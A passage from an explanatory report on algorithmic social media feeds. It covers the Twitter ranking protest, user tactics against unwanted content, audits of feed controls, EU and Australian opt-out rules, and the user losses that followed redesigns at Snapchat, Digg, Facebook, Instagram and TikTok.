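Protesters also care unusually strongly about the platform. Some #RIPTwitter tweets declared affection for the site, and DeVito and colleagues describe the participants as some of its most vocal power users. People who have lost interest in a platform have little reason to campaign about its feed and may open it less often instead. Counting complaints can therefore miss the users most likely to gradually leave.

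Twitter also didn't make the change people had feared. Slate reported that the new system picked a small number of tweets from followed accounts and placed them at the top of the feed, newest first. The rest of the feed stayed in chronological order, and refreshing the page pushed the ranked tweets down out of sight. Someone who expected Twitter to lose its live character could open the app in March 2016 and find that character largely intact. Under the expectation-confirmation model, that person had little reason to leave.

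Twitter's ranked feed was the default, so people could accept it by doing nothing. Those who objected could switch it off instead of leaving Twitter. Before the change, one #RIPTwitter user had said that an option to go back to chronological order would mean "no harm done".

Still, companies cannot always ignore protests. Instagram backed down in 2022 after users complained about recommended videos. *Instagram versus Women of Color* (De, 2024) studied the objections of women of colour who were among those users.

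### What the 2% figure can't show

An opt-out rate includes only people who noticed a change, disliked it, knew about the setting and bothered to use it. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that some Twitter users might not have noticed the new feed and others might not have known they could turn it off. An opt-out rate of 2% could mean that 2% of users disliked the ranked feed and all of them switched it off. It could also mean that 20% disliked it, a quarter of those knew about the setting and 40% of those who knew used it (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 2%).

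The figure also excludes people who disliked the change and quit, since someone who left for good in March 2016 had no reason to look for the setting first.

The 2023 X trial suggests that the way a platform offers the choice of feed can matter a lot. When the trial began, X offered the two feeds as tabs, and about 24% of participants were using the chronological one. That share isn't directly comparable with Twitter's 2%, because the participants were all fairly regular users in the United States, and by 2023 the ranked feed contained far more that they might dislike, including posts from accounts they didn't follow. But the gap is a good reason not to treat the 2% as the share of people who wanted a chronological feed.

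If 2% of 310 million monthly users opted out, that was about 6 million people, nearly 90 times the number of accounts in the hashtag study. Evidently, many people who preferred chronological order opted out without joining the protest.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, more people say they prefer a chronological feed (46%) than a ranked one (26%), according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users of social media, however, 44% preferred the ranked feed and 38% the chronological one.

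There are several possible reasons for that reversal. Ranking may lead people who dislike it to spend somewhat less time on social media. Heavy users also give an algorithm more behaviour to learn from, so their ranked feeds may be better. Or people who enjoy social media may be more content with whatever feed they have. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Its pattern also differs from the one in the X trial, where people on the chronological feed had been using X more often than the others. Choosing that feed on X takes some knowledge of the site, which frequent users are more likely to have, whereas anyone can state a preference in a survey.

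More people than before see social media as manipulative, divisive and bad for democracy, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026). People can hold this view of social media as a whole and still like their own feeds.

Recent studies suggest that some users now have a fairly accurate idea of how ranking works. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the young adults surveyed thought feed algorithms mainly follow patterns of engagement, which is broadly what X's published code does. Dissatisfied participants thought the algorithms had an agenda unrelated to their preferences. When shown a feed designed to maximise engagement, one participant called it a "war zone", and another said users "are no longer themselves; they're literally their news feed".

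These theories are more specific than most of the tweets from 2016, but that may be because the researchers asked people for their explanations. Even people who know that a feed follows engagement can't predict the next post. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier research in which users often found feed algorithms unpredictable and unintuitive, and says that many look back fondly on chronological order.

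Some people who have moved to a chronological platform still like ranked feeds. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) reports interviews with users of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose main feeds are chronological. Participants generally preferred that order. One liked it because nobody was manipulating it and it showed clearly what she had missed. But another missed having the most relevant posts at the top, and a third, who was frustrated with Twitter's algorithm, was happier with Bluesky's. Mastodon users often say that their feeds don't use "an algorithm", although sorting posts by time is also an algorithm. They mean a system that tries to hold their attention, so some apparent opposition to ranking may be opposition to that purpose.

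Governments have begun to act on these complaints. In September, Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026) reported that the Australian government had moved to make chronological feeds the default. Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with a provision on algorithms in November, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). The group that campaigned for those laws is now asking the UK to let people choose whether to have recommendations. If platforms have to make chronological feeds the default, the share of users who switch to a ranked feed will be as hard to interpret as Twitter's 2%, because it will leave out people who would have liked ranking but never found the setting.

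## How users resist a feed without leaving

Many people who dislike their feeds stay and try to change them. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), about how people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse, calls leaving "exit" and trying to improve things from inside "voice". Customers who can easily leave have less reason to complain, but managers have more reason to listen to complaints from customers they think might leave.

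The #RIPTwitter protest was voice in the usual sense, since users were telling a company what they thought. Users can also exercise voice more privately by skipping a video or pressing "not interested" to try to correct the algorithm, perhaps without any employee hearing about it. This takes less effort than a campaign, but users have to guess whether it worked.

### Unwanted videos that keep coming back

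For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023. The researchers chose people who could describe content they were trying to avoid, so the interviews show how people deal with the problem but not how common it is. The unwanted videos included wedding content, conspiracy theories, stand-up comedy and sexually suggestive "thirst traps".

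Participants had theories about where these videos came from. One said a friend had borrowed their phone to search for a health topic, and videos tagged #antibiotics had appeared ever since. Another thought a single search had shaped their feed for five weeks. Others blamed their friends' tastes, or videos that had kept looping after they put the phone down.

The table shows their main tactics.

| Tactic | People using it (of 14) | What they said about it |
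|---|---|---|
| Scrolling away quickly | 9 | They believed TikTok counts the time spent on each video |
| Engaging more with videos they liked | 4 | They hoped these would crowd out the others |
| Filtering keywords | 2 | The words disappeared, but similar videos arrived under other words |
| Blocking accounts | 2 | Other accounts posted the same kind of video |
| Pressing "Not interested" | 2 | The button was hard to find |
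| Unfollowing accounts | 2 | They expected any effect to be slow |
| Deleting the app | 1 | This person had failed to remove the videos by other means |

One participant filtered seven wedding-related words, including "bride" and "engagement", and still saw wedding videos. Vera and Ghosh call this experience "algorithmic persistence", in which users make a serious effort to remove unwanted content but, as far as they can tell, the feed doesn't respond.

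The person who left had been getting videos about a "perfect" lifestyle of early rising, green juice and workouts. The other 13 stayed, and four of them spent more than two hours a day on TikTok, so people evidently can use a feed heavily even when they can't fix it.

The interviews can't show whether TikTok ignored these efforts, because Vera and Ghosh had no record of what participants watched. Someone who lingers on an annoying video may signal interest in it without meaning to, as the research on "tolerance" found. People who had easily got rid of a subject would also have had little reason to volunteer for the interviews. Vera and Ghosh suggest settling the question with an audit that uses automated accounts.

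### Do the buttons work?

Two audits tested YouTube's controls directly and got very different results. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited about 23,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback depending on the volunteer's group or, in one group, none. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterwards.

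| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing the video from the watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. Blocking a channel probably worked better than the other options because it is a simple rule, whereas with "not interested" the system has to infer what the user objected to.

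*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched many videos on one subject, then tried to get rid of them by repeatedly using a single method. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the subject's videos from the home page on average, but it made little difference to the videos YouTube suggests alongside the one a person is watching.

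The accounts could change their recommendations unusually easily because they had short histories, repeatedly rejected the subject, and never went back to it. Mozilla's volunteers kept watching according to their own habits. A very persistent user might therefore clear an unwanted subject from their home page, while someone who presses the button now and then will probably notice little change. The two audits judged similarity differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

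Some users also don't know about the controls a feed offers. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it, so fewer than half of all respondents had ever pressed it. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

A platform's explanations of why it shows a video can also mislead people about how to change their feed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on accounts that had never commented on a TikTok video. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos". A user who believed that explanation might stop commenting and see no difference in their feed.

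### Retraining, resetting and starting again

Deliberate liking seems to work better for adding wanted content to a feed than for removing unwanted content. In the bot experiment by Baumann and colleagues, it filled TikTok feeds with the chosen subjects but left many unrelated videos. One person Vera and Ghosh interviewed used the same method by hand, rewatching favourite videos several times.

A more drastic option is to reset the feed, which TikTok has allowed for its For You feed since 2023. Instagram added a similar reset in 2024. The app then recommends posts much as it would to a newcomer, so people also lose the recommendations they liked. A reset may permanently remove unwanted videos that came from one odd search. But the feed learns from the user's behaviour again, so unwanted videos that they habitually watch will probably return. New feeds adapted to Baumann's bots within about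 an hour of viewing, so this could happen within an evening or two.

Some people open a second account on the same platform and use each for different topics, such as cooking on one and politics on the other, so each account builds up its own history. Sharing an account has the opposite effect, because one feed has to serve two people. One of the TikTok users wanted to block some creators, but he shared an account with his wife, who made videos herself and asked him not to.

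Second accounts also make it harder to count people who leave or join. If an annoyed user abandons one account and opens another, a researcher counting accounts will record one departure and one arrival, although the same person is still using the app.

### Hiding the feed or switching tabs

Browser extensions let people change a feed without the platform's cooperation. In *"I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted"* (2020), Lyngs and colleagues tested one that removed Facebook's feed. They assigned 58 students to lose the feed, to see reminders of why they had opened the site, or to get a plain white background for comparison. They tracked the students' use for six weeks and applied the changes in the middle weeks. Removing the feed helped students stay on task, but some worried about missing information.

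Those students could still use everything else on Facebook, including messages and groups. Extensions give users an option between putting up with the feed and leaving, but they usually work only in a desktop browser. Neil Rubenking, a writer for PC Mag, had a simpler method that works on any screen. He told The New Daily, in *Feel like social media is less friendly?*, that he covered each post with his hand, leaving only the name visible, and scrolled on if it didn't come from someone he knew.

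The chronological tab does a similar job without extra software, but it is much less useful if users must select it every time they open the app. Until January 2026, Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice for users in the Netherlands, which led to a court case.

### Posting less

People can also keep reading and stop contributing. According to The New Daily, the privacy company Incogni asked 1,000 American users how their posting had changed over five years. Of these, 55% said they were posting less and 10% said they were posting more. Among Gen Z, 60% were posting less. Incogni concluded that people were participating less without abandoning their accounts.

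The survey contains little evidence that ranking caused this. When Incogni asked about decisions to abandon social media completely, respondents most often mentioned privacy and security (51%) and harassment, bullying or hate speech (41%), followed by wasted time and mental health (32% each). Incogni sells privacy services, so it had a commercial interest in the privacy result. The comparison also relies on people's memory of how much they posted five years earlier, and someone who has left university or had children may post less on any platform.

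Ranking could still contribute if recommended videos push friends' posts out of sight, because people who post for their friends would get fewer replies and might stop posting. This is plausible because Americans already spend very little of their Instagram time on friends' posts, but the survey didn't test it.

The New Daily also cites the analytics firm Socialinsider, which studied 70 million posts and found engagement falling on nearly every major platform. That doesn't confirm that people are posting less, because engagement per post can also fall when more posts compete for the same readers.

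In Hirschman's terms, posting less is a partial exit that hardly anyone notices. The company can still show these users advertisements, but it loses some of their posts and can't learn from their silence what was wrong.

### Controls that platforms offer

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users tell the app what they want to see by changing the list of interests it has inferred from their activity. Instagram began testing the tool on Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

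Instagram's tool for seeing and removing the topics that shape a feed should help someone whose feed depends too much on one stray search. It may help less with complaints that don't correspond to a topic, such as seeing too much anger or too few posts from friends. It isn't clear how many people use the tool, or whether those who do are more likely to stay.

Very few users have adopted other optional tools. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared the safety measures that Meta and TikTok described to European regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits. Among users under 18, take-up of tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls was often below 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use break reminders if they had to turn them on.

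Those tools limit how long people use an app, so they may be less attractive than a better feed. Still, the figures suggest that people won't necessarily use a control just because it exists. A company may also have reasons to stop a tool from working too well. TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, according to Chapman and Steinberg. Many of the documents became public through the people suing the companies, and those people had an interest in choosing damaging ones.

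### The European right to an unprofiled feed

Since companies have little reason to promote controls that reduce use, some governments now require them. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Profiling means using personal data, such as past views, to predict what someone will like. Article 27(3) requires platforms to make the choice easy to reach, and Article 25 bans manipulative designs.

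The law does not require the unprofiled version to be the default or to be in chronological order. TikTok said in 2023 that its version would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Someone who turns off personalisation on TikTok to avoid strangers' videos could see more of them.

In April 2025 four organisations, including the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), complained that Meta had made its non-profiled feed hard to find and had prevented people from setting it as the default. One of them, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, then sued Meta in the Netherlands (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Facebook and Instagram switched back to the profiled feed when a user reopened the app or moved to another part of it. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District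 Court ruled that this broke the law, because making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy.

The court ordered Meta to remember a user's choice of feed and to make the alternative feed easy to reach on pages where it was hard to find. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in March 2026 (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). It also doubled the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day.

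How easily users can find the other feed could affect take-up. Bits of Freedom argued that users might not realise that a small downward arrow beside "For You" opened it, but the judges rejected this because they thought people would recognise the arrow as a menu. The YouTube survey suggests that the judges may have been too optimistic, since many people don't notice even a control on a site they use regularly.

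The group also complained that the alternative version lacked important functions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set this aside because the group hadn't based a claim on it. People who try the unprofiled feed and return to the usual one may be going back for those functions rather than the recommendations.

Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and the changes apply only in the Netherlands. Other EU users have a right to an unprofiled feed, but the European Commission has not said exactly how easy the choice must be. The law granting this right had been in force for some time by August 2025, when, as Fabbri notes, the Commission, its main enforcer, was still looking for a contractor to find out, among other things, how often people switch to such a feed.

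The DSA also requires yearly independent audits, but these weren't designed to answer that question. Solarova and colleagues examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that auditors used inconsistent methods with little technical depth. Their techniques come from financial auditing and check whether a control exists and works at one moment. A setting could therefore pass the audit and stop working the next morning.

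### Australia and American teenagers

The Australian government's draft law of September 2026 would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026). Users over 16 could choose personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. Contrary to some early coverage, the plan does not make the chronological feed the default. It also does not specify the order of posts.

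Parliament passed the law on 25 November. It lets the communications minister set the rules, but the government is still consulting on them and has announced a 12-month transition for the whole law, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Companies that break the new duty could pay up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

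A notification should reach far more people than a setting buried in a menu, but many will dismiss it without reading it. Most experts consulted by Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, preferred an opt-in system, in which people would get algorithmic recommendations only if they asked for them. People who ignored the notification would then see only accounts they follow. The default could therefore affect platform use more than the option to change it.

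The latest opt-out in the United States comes from a legal settlement. In August 2026, Meta settled with state attorneys general who had accused it of designing addictive products for children. The agreements require changes to Facebook and Instagram and could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

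Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that from December, US users aged 13 to 17 can choose a main Instagram feed and a Reels feed that show only accounts they follow, newest first. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this the default. Teenagers who choose it can still open the For You feed. Adults and users outside the US don't get the new option (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out of the Instagram*).

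Letting parents set the default could help teenagers who wouldn't change it themselves. But this depends on parents supervising the account, and according to the lawsuit documents, parental controls were among the tools that very few people used.

| Rule | What users must be able to choose | Feed for people who do nothing | Take-up and effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Recommendations without profiling | Usually the profiled feed | Unclear |
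| Dutch court order | The same, with a choice that lasts and is easy to reach | The profiled feed | Unclear |
| Australia | Recommendations or followed accounts only | Rules not final | Not yet in operation |
| Instagram, US teenagers | Followed accounts only, newest first | The ranked feed, unless a parent changes it | Too early to tell |

### Does control keep people who would otherwise leave?

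Control over a feed could plausibly keep people on a platform. The TikTok user who deleted their account might have stayed if one of their tactics had worked. Vera and Ghosh suggest that when people's tactics repeatedly fail, they come to believe the platform is deliberately resisting them. If so, a button that does nothing could be worse than no button, though one departure among 14 people is very weak evidence.

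Letting people opt out of ranking could also make them more likely to leave. People who lose their ranked feed use a platform less, as the trials and Mosseri's figures for Instagram showed, and they had lower retention in company holdouts. But the trials put people on a chronological feed regardless of preference, while an opt-out moves only those who ask. On Twitter, those people spent more time than other users.

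The people who wrote these laws may not see lower use as a failure. Constantin points out that Australia's legislators were hoping for the drop in time spent that Mosseri presented as a warning. A teenager who switches to a feed of followed accounts, spends half as long on Instagram and keeps their account for years would be a success for the states but a loss for Meta.

To find out whether a feed control prevents departures, a platform would have to give it to a random group of users and compare that whole group, including people who never used the control, with users who didn't get it. The effect would probably be small. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 users leave in a month, as on TipTop, and that 10 of them leave because they can't get rid of unwanted posts. If two of those 10 find the control and it works for one of them, departures fall from 30 to 29. Reliably detecting that difference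 would take about 450,000 users in each group, which large platforms could easily provide.

The Dutch case may have created something close to an experiment. Meta delayed the changes for about 4% of Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands until mid-March 2026, citing technical problems. If those users were otherwise similar to the rest, comparing the two groups would show whether a lasting choice of feed affected use or departures over the ten weeks of the delay. Outsiders can't make that comparison without Meta's data. They could compare the Netherlands with Belgium or Germany, where the old design remained, but they would need good estimates of use in each country and a way to account for other differences between the countries.

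## Feed redesigns and the user losses that followed

When a platform gives everyone a new feed at about the same time, researchers have no comparison group and can only compare use before and after the change. The best-known accounts of redesigns driving users away, such as those of Digg and Snapchat, rely on this kind of comparison. Some of these redesigns probably did cause users to leave, but other things were changing at the same time, and most of the losses were small or brief.

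### Snapchat in 2018

Snapchat, an app for sending photos and videos that disappear, has the clearest published record of user losses after a feed redesign. Its owner, Snap, introduced the redesign in November 2017 and gave it to most users around February 2018. The new layout separated friends' messages from celebrities' (Vanian, 2018, *Wall Street Is Somewhat Hopeful Despite Snap’s User Drop*). More than 1.2 million people signed a petition asking Snap to undo it.

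Snapchat's daily users then fell for the first time, according to 9to5Mac's *Snapchat blames controversial redesign for its first-ever decline in active users* (2018). Snap (2018) reported a 2% drop, from 191 million to 188 million. The table also includes figures from the company's other quarterly results.

| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2017 | 173 | +7 |
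| July–September 2017 | 178 | +5 |
| October–December 2017 | 187 | +9 |
| January–March 2018 | 191 | +4 |
| April–June 2018 | 188 | −3 |
| July–September 2018 | 186 | −2 |
| October–December 2018 | 186 | 0 |
| January–March 2019 | 190 | +4 |
| April–June 2019 | 203 | +13 |

Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, said "the disruption caused by our redesign" had led people to use the app slightly less often (PYMNTS, 2018). MacRumors (2018) reported that the redesign had lost Snapchat millions of subscribers, but also that the number of people using it each month was still growing.

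Both can be true because Snap counts a daily user as someone who opens the app at least once in 24 hours, and averages these counts over the quarter. If 21 million people each skipped one more day a week, the average would fall by 3 million without anyone leaving. The redesign may also have driven some people away for good while newcomers replaced them in the monthly total, but the published figures can't show how many.

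Snapchat also faced strong competition from Instagram, which had copied its main feature, Stories, in 2016. Firstpost (2018) cites a report that Snapchat's growth slowed by 82% afterwards. But Snapchat still added 9 million daily users in the last quarter of 2017, more than a year after Instagram copied Stories. Competition therefore doesn't easily explain why Snapchat began losing users just after the redesign, though Instagram may have made it easier for annoyed users to spend their time elsewhere.

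Snapchat's daily user count passed its old peak a year after it first fell. By then Snap had changed parts of the redesign, and Spiegel said in August 2018 that the company had dealt with the main frustrations. Snap had also rebuilt its Android app, and it credited new face-altering effects with 7 to 9 million of the 13 million users it gained in the spring of 2019. Snapchat as a whole recovered from the losses, but some of the later users may never have seen the old design.

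The redesign did not immediately hurt Snap's income. Revenue in the quarter of the fall was 44% higher than a year earlier.

### How a before-and-after comparison misleads

The change in use after a redesign has two parts:

observed change = effect of the redesign + change that would have happened anyway

To estimate how many users a platform lost because of a redesign, an analyst has to assume how many it would have had without the change, since nobody can observe that number. Snapchat had 188 million daily users in the spring of 2018, and estimates of its losses from the redesign depend heavily on that assumption.

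| Assumption about daily users without the redesign | Expected number (millions) | Implied effect (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a year earlier | 173 | +15 |
| The same as the previous quarter | 191 | −3 |
| Growth of 4 million, as in the previous quarter | 195 | −7 |
| Growth of 6 million, the average of the previous three quarters | 197 | −9 |

The first assumption is clearly unreasonable, since Snapchat had been growing throughout the year. The other three all suggest a loss, but the largest loss is three times the smallest. Even these three may use the wrong baseline, because many users already had the redesign by February, so the first quarter of 2018 was only partly before the change. Reports can also confuse the baselines. PYMNTS described the 2% fall as a change from the previous year, but Snap's daily users had risen by 8% year over year.

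Companies also tend to redesign a feed when something is going wrong. If use was already falling, it may keep falling after the change, and people will wrongly blame the redesign. If a company acts after one unusually bad month, use may recover by itself, and the company may wrongly credit the redesign.

A comparison group helps with both problems. Suppose a platform changes its feed in one country and use falls by 5%, while use in a similar country with the old feed falls by 3%. The best estimate is then that the new feed reduced use by 2 percentage points, provided that use in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Meta's economist made this kind of comparison between India and other countries after India banned TikTok. Outsiders don't have the figures to do this for most redesigns.

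The choice of cases can also mislead, because people keep discussing redesigns that were followed by losses and soon forget the ones that had little effect. The switch to a ranked feed in 2016 prompted the hashtag #RIPTwitter, but Twitter's user numbers did not drop that spring. If they had dropped for any reason, the switch would now be a famous example of a redesign that drove users away.

### Digg and Reddit in 2010

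Digg was a site where people submitted links and voted them up or down, and the most popular links reached a front page that everyone saw. On 25 August 2010 it replaced the whole site with a new version. The new site opened on a page of links from people and publishers the user followed, let publishers submit their own articles automatically, and removed the "bury" button for voting links down.

Digg's 2010 redesign took away much of ordinary users' influence over the front page. They protested by filling it with links to Reddit, a rival site that also ranked links by votes. The traffic-measurement firm Hitwise estimated that within about a month, visits to Digg had fallen by 26% in the United States and 34% in Britain.

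Digg's new chief executive, Matt Williams, apologised, and the company brought back the bury button and some other features, but not the old site. In October it laid off 37% of its staff. The loss of users was lasting, and in July 2012 its owners sold the site for a reported $500,000.

Reddit's monthly page views rose from about 250 million in January 2010 to 829 million in December. Digg users surely contributed, but Reddit had been growing before Digg's August redesign, so they can't account for the whole increase. Reddit would also have eventually gained some of these users if Digg had kept its old design and continued to decline.

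Technical failures are another possible cause. The new Digg was often slow or unavailable in its first weeks, and some people may have left more because of this than because of the new feed. Digg also faced competition from Facebook and Twitter, where people increasingly shared links with friends and followers. That competition was one reason Digg added a feed of followed accounts.

Despite these complications, Digg is the strongest case of a redesign causing people to move. The fall was large and immediate, and protesters named the features they wanted back and the site they were moving to.

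### Facebook in 2018

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts from friends and family higher, especially those likely to start conversations, and show fewer posts from businesses and publishers. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Three weeks later, Zuckerberg told investors that changes to Facebook had cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day. With 1.4 billion daily users, that was a little over two minutes each. He was describing changes made in the previous quarter, chiefly one that showed people fewer viral videos, though accounts often attribute the drop to the January change.

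In the last quarter of 2017, before the January announcement, Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada also fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million. The number returned to 185 million in the first quarter of 2018, as Facebook rolled out the new ranking.

Facebook's daily users in Europe fell from 282 million to 279 million in the following quarter. The fall came after the ranking change, but Facebook attributed it to the European Union's new privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The company had an interest in blaming a law rather than its own product, but its explanation is supported by the fact that daily users did not fall similarly in the United States and Canada.

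Zuckerberg presented the lost time as a tradeoff for making Facebook better for people. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked documents in which staff discussed another motive, a decline in commenting, liking and resharing during 2017. If that was a motive, Facebook changed its ranking partly because users were already becoming less active, which makes it even harder to estimate the effect of the change by comparing totals from before and after.

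The two-minute drop is still informative, because Facebook could measure the effect of showing fewer viral videos by comparing users with and without the change. It shows how much a company can reduce the time people spend on its feed with almost no change in the number who open it.

### Instagram in 2022

In the spring and summer of 2022, Instagram tested a redesigned feed on some users in which each photo or video filled the screen, as on TikTok. It was also adding more recommendations to everyone's feed. In late July, Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner, two of its most followed users, shared a post asking the company to "make Instagram Instagram again", and a petition with the same demand gathered hundreds of thousands of signatures.

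Adam Mosseri at first defended the direction of the changes. On 28 July he told the newsletter Platformer that Instagram would end the full-screen test and temporarily reduce recommendations. He said people were frustrated with the new design and the usage data wasn't good either.

Instagram published none of that data, so it is unclear whether people in the test left, used the app less, or responded less to what they saw. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the figures influenced the decision and how much the celebrities did. But testing with a comparison group gave Instagram a chance to see a problem while most users still had the old feed, which Digg and Snapchat did not have when they launched their redesigns.

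Instagram dropped the full-screen design, but the recommendations came back. In the same week as the protest, Zuckerberg had told investors that recommendations made up about 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed and slightly more on Instagram, and that he expected those shares to more than double by the end of 2023. The US antitrust case showed that by January 2025, Americans were spending most of their Instagram time on recommended videos. The gradual increase met much less organised opposition than the sudden change had. The recommendations may also have improved, as Mosseri had promised to work on them before increasing them again.

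### TikTok's new owners in 2026

In January 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, kept 19.9%, while Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US users' data and keep the algorithm in Oracle's cloud.

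Many users expected TikTok to get worse after its US takeover. In the five days after the deal, Americans deleted the app nearly 150% more often than before, according to figures from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower in EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app's US takeover*. Meanwhile, US downloads of the rival app UpScrolled, which a former Oracle employee built (Fortune, 2026), grew more than tenfold.

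A 150% increase in app deletions can involve only a small share of users. Suppose one in a thousand of TikTok's 92 million daily US users normally deletes the app each day. That is 92,000 people, and a 150% rise would make it 230,000. Over five days, the extra deletions would total 690,000, or 0.75% of daily users, and some of those people would later reinstall the app.

Daily use estimates from another firm, Similarweb, give a better idea of the loss. The figures below come from Gülen's (2026) *TikTok US usage rebounds to 90 million after ownership transition* and EMARKETER's *TikTok user activity bounces back following errors and uninstalls*.

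| App | Usual daily US users | Lowest or highest point after the deal | Early February |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 92 million | 86–88 million (lowest) | Over 90 million |
| UpScrolled | Not given | 138,500 (highest) | About 68,000 |
| Skylight Social | Not given | 81,200 (highest) | 56,300 |

TikTok lost 4 to 6 million daily users. At their peaks, the two rivals had about 220,000 daily users between them. Even if all of those people had quit TikTok, they would account for at most 5.5% of the fall. Most of the others either went without TikTok for a few days or used a larger platform than either rival. Social Media Today notes that RedNote and Instagram also drew more interest, and that TikTok downloads declined.

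The feed is only one of several possible causes. A data centre outage lasting several days began around the same time. Creators struggled to upload videos or saw them stuck under review, and some new videos showed no views. Rumours of censorship spread, and some celebrities said they were deleting their accounts. TikTok blamed the outage for all these problems, and use recovered once it fixed them. The timing of the recovery fits TikTok's explanation, but it would also fit a brief protest that people lost interest in.

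Privacy was another stated reason. TikTok rewrote its US terms on 23 January (Duong and Naidu, 2026, *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*). Users objected to a passage saying that TikTok might collect data about their immigration status or sexual orientation, but the August 2024 version already had similar wording. The change of owner seems to have led people to read or reread terms that had been in place for more than a year.

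The retrained algorithm almost certainly did not cause the deletions, because the venture had announced the retraining as a future plan. Some people may have deleted the app because of how they expected the new owners to change the feed, just as the #RIPTwitter protesters had reacted to a ranking they hadn't yet seen. Others probably mistook the effects of the outage for signs that the algorithm had already changed.

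Outsiders still know little about how the algorithm changed afterwards. On 29 May 2026 Markey (2026), a US senator, wrote to the venture's head that ByteDance had licensed its algorithm to the venture, and that the venture had given no timetable for retraining it. He asked whether the retraining would cover the whole recommendation system or only parts of it. In a July memo, the Justice Department wrote that the venture "has revised the content recommendation algorithm", according to Tubefilter's *TikTok’s return to U.S. government devices represents easing tensions* (2026). The memo also put on record the department's earlier advice, which relied on statements in a letter from the venture's own general counsel (Justice Department, 2026). Neither the date nor the size of the revision is public, so outsiders cannot link it to a change in use.

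The venture claimed in January that more than 200 million Americans used TikTok, and Reuters reported about 200 million in July. Both figures are rounded, and they were not measured the same way. They make a mass departure unlikely, but they would not show a loss of several million users.

A fall in daily use by the summer would also have been hard to attribute to the new owners, because daily use was already falling. Apptopia's *TikTok DAU Growth Has Fallen, Churned Users Are Not Going to Competitors* estimates that daily US use was lower in every month of 2025 than in the same month of 2024. Monthly users fell by an average of only 0.7%, so the decline came mostly from people opening TikTok less often. Apptopia counts someone as churned if they used the app between 30 and 60 days ago but not in the last 30 days. Churn rose by 47% between January and December 2025, though many churned users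 later came back.

Apptopia found that the people who didn't come back also spent less time on Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, and more on television apps such as Pluto TV and gambling apps such as DraftKings. Some of this may be seasonal, since betting rises during the American football season. Still, counting sign-ups at rival platforms would miss these people.

Americans couldn't download TikTok from 19 January to 14 February 2025, when it faced a ban, and daily use dropped sharply. Comparing early 2026 with early 2025 would therefore make the new owners look better than comparing it with the end of 2025.

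### X in the summer of 2026

At X, by contrast, users were already complaining about the feed before the company changed it. Elon Musk, who owns X, called for an overhaul of the algorithm in June 2026. On 13 July Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced a change that would show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", the accounts they follow that also follow them.

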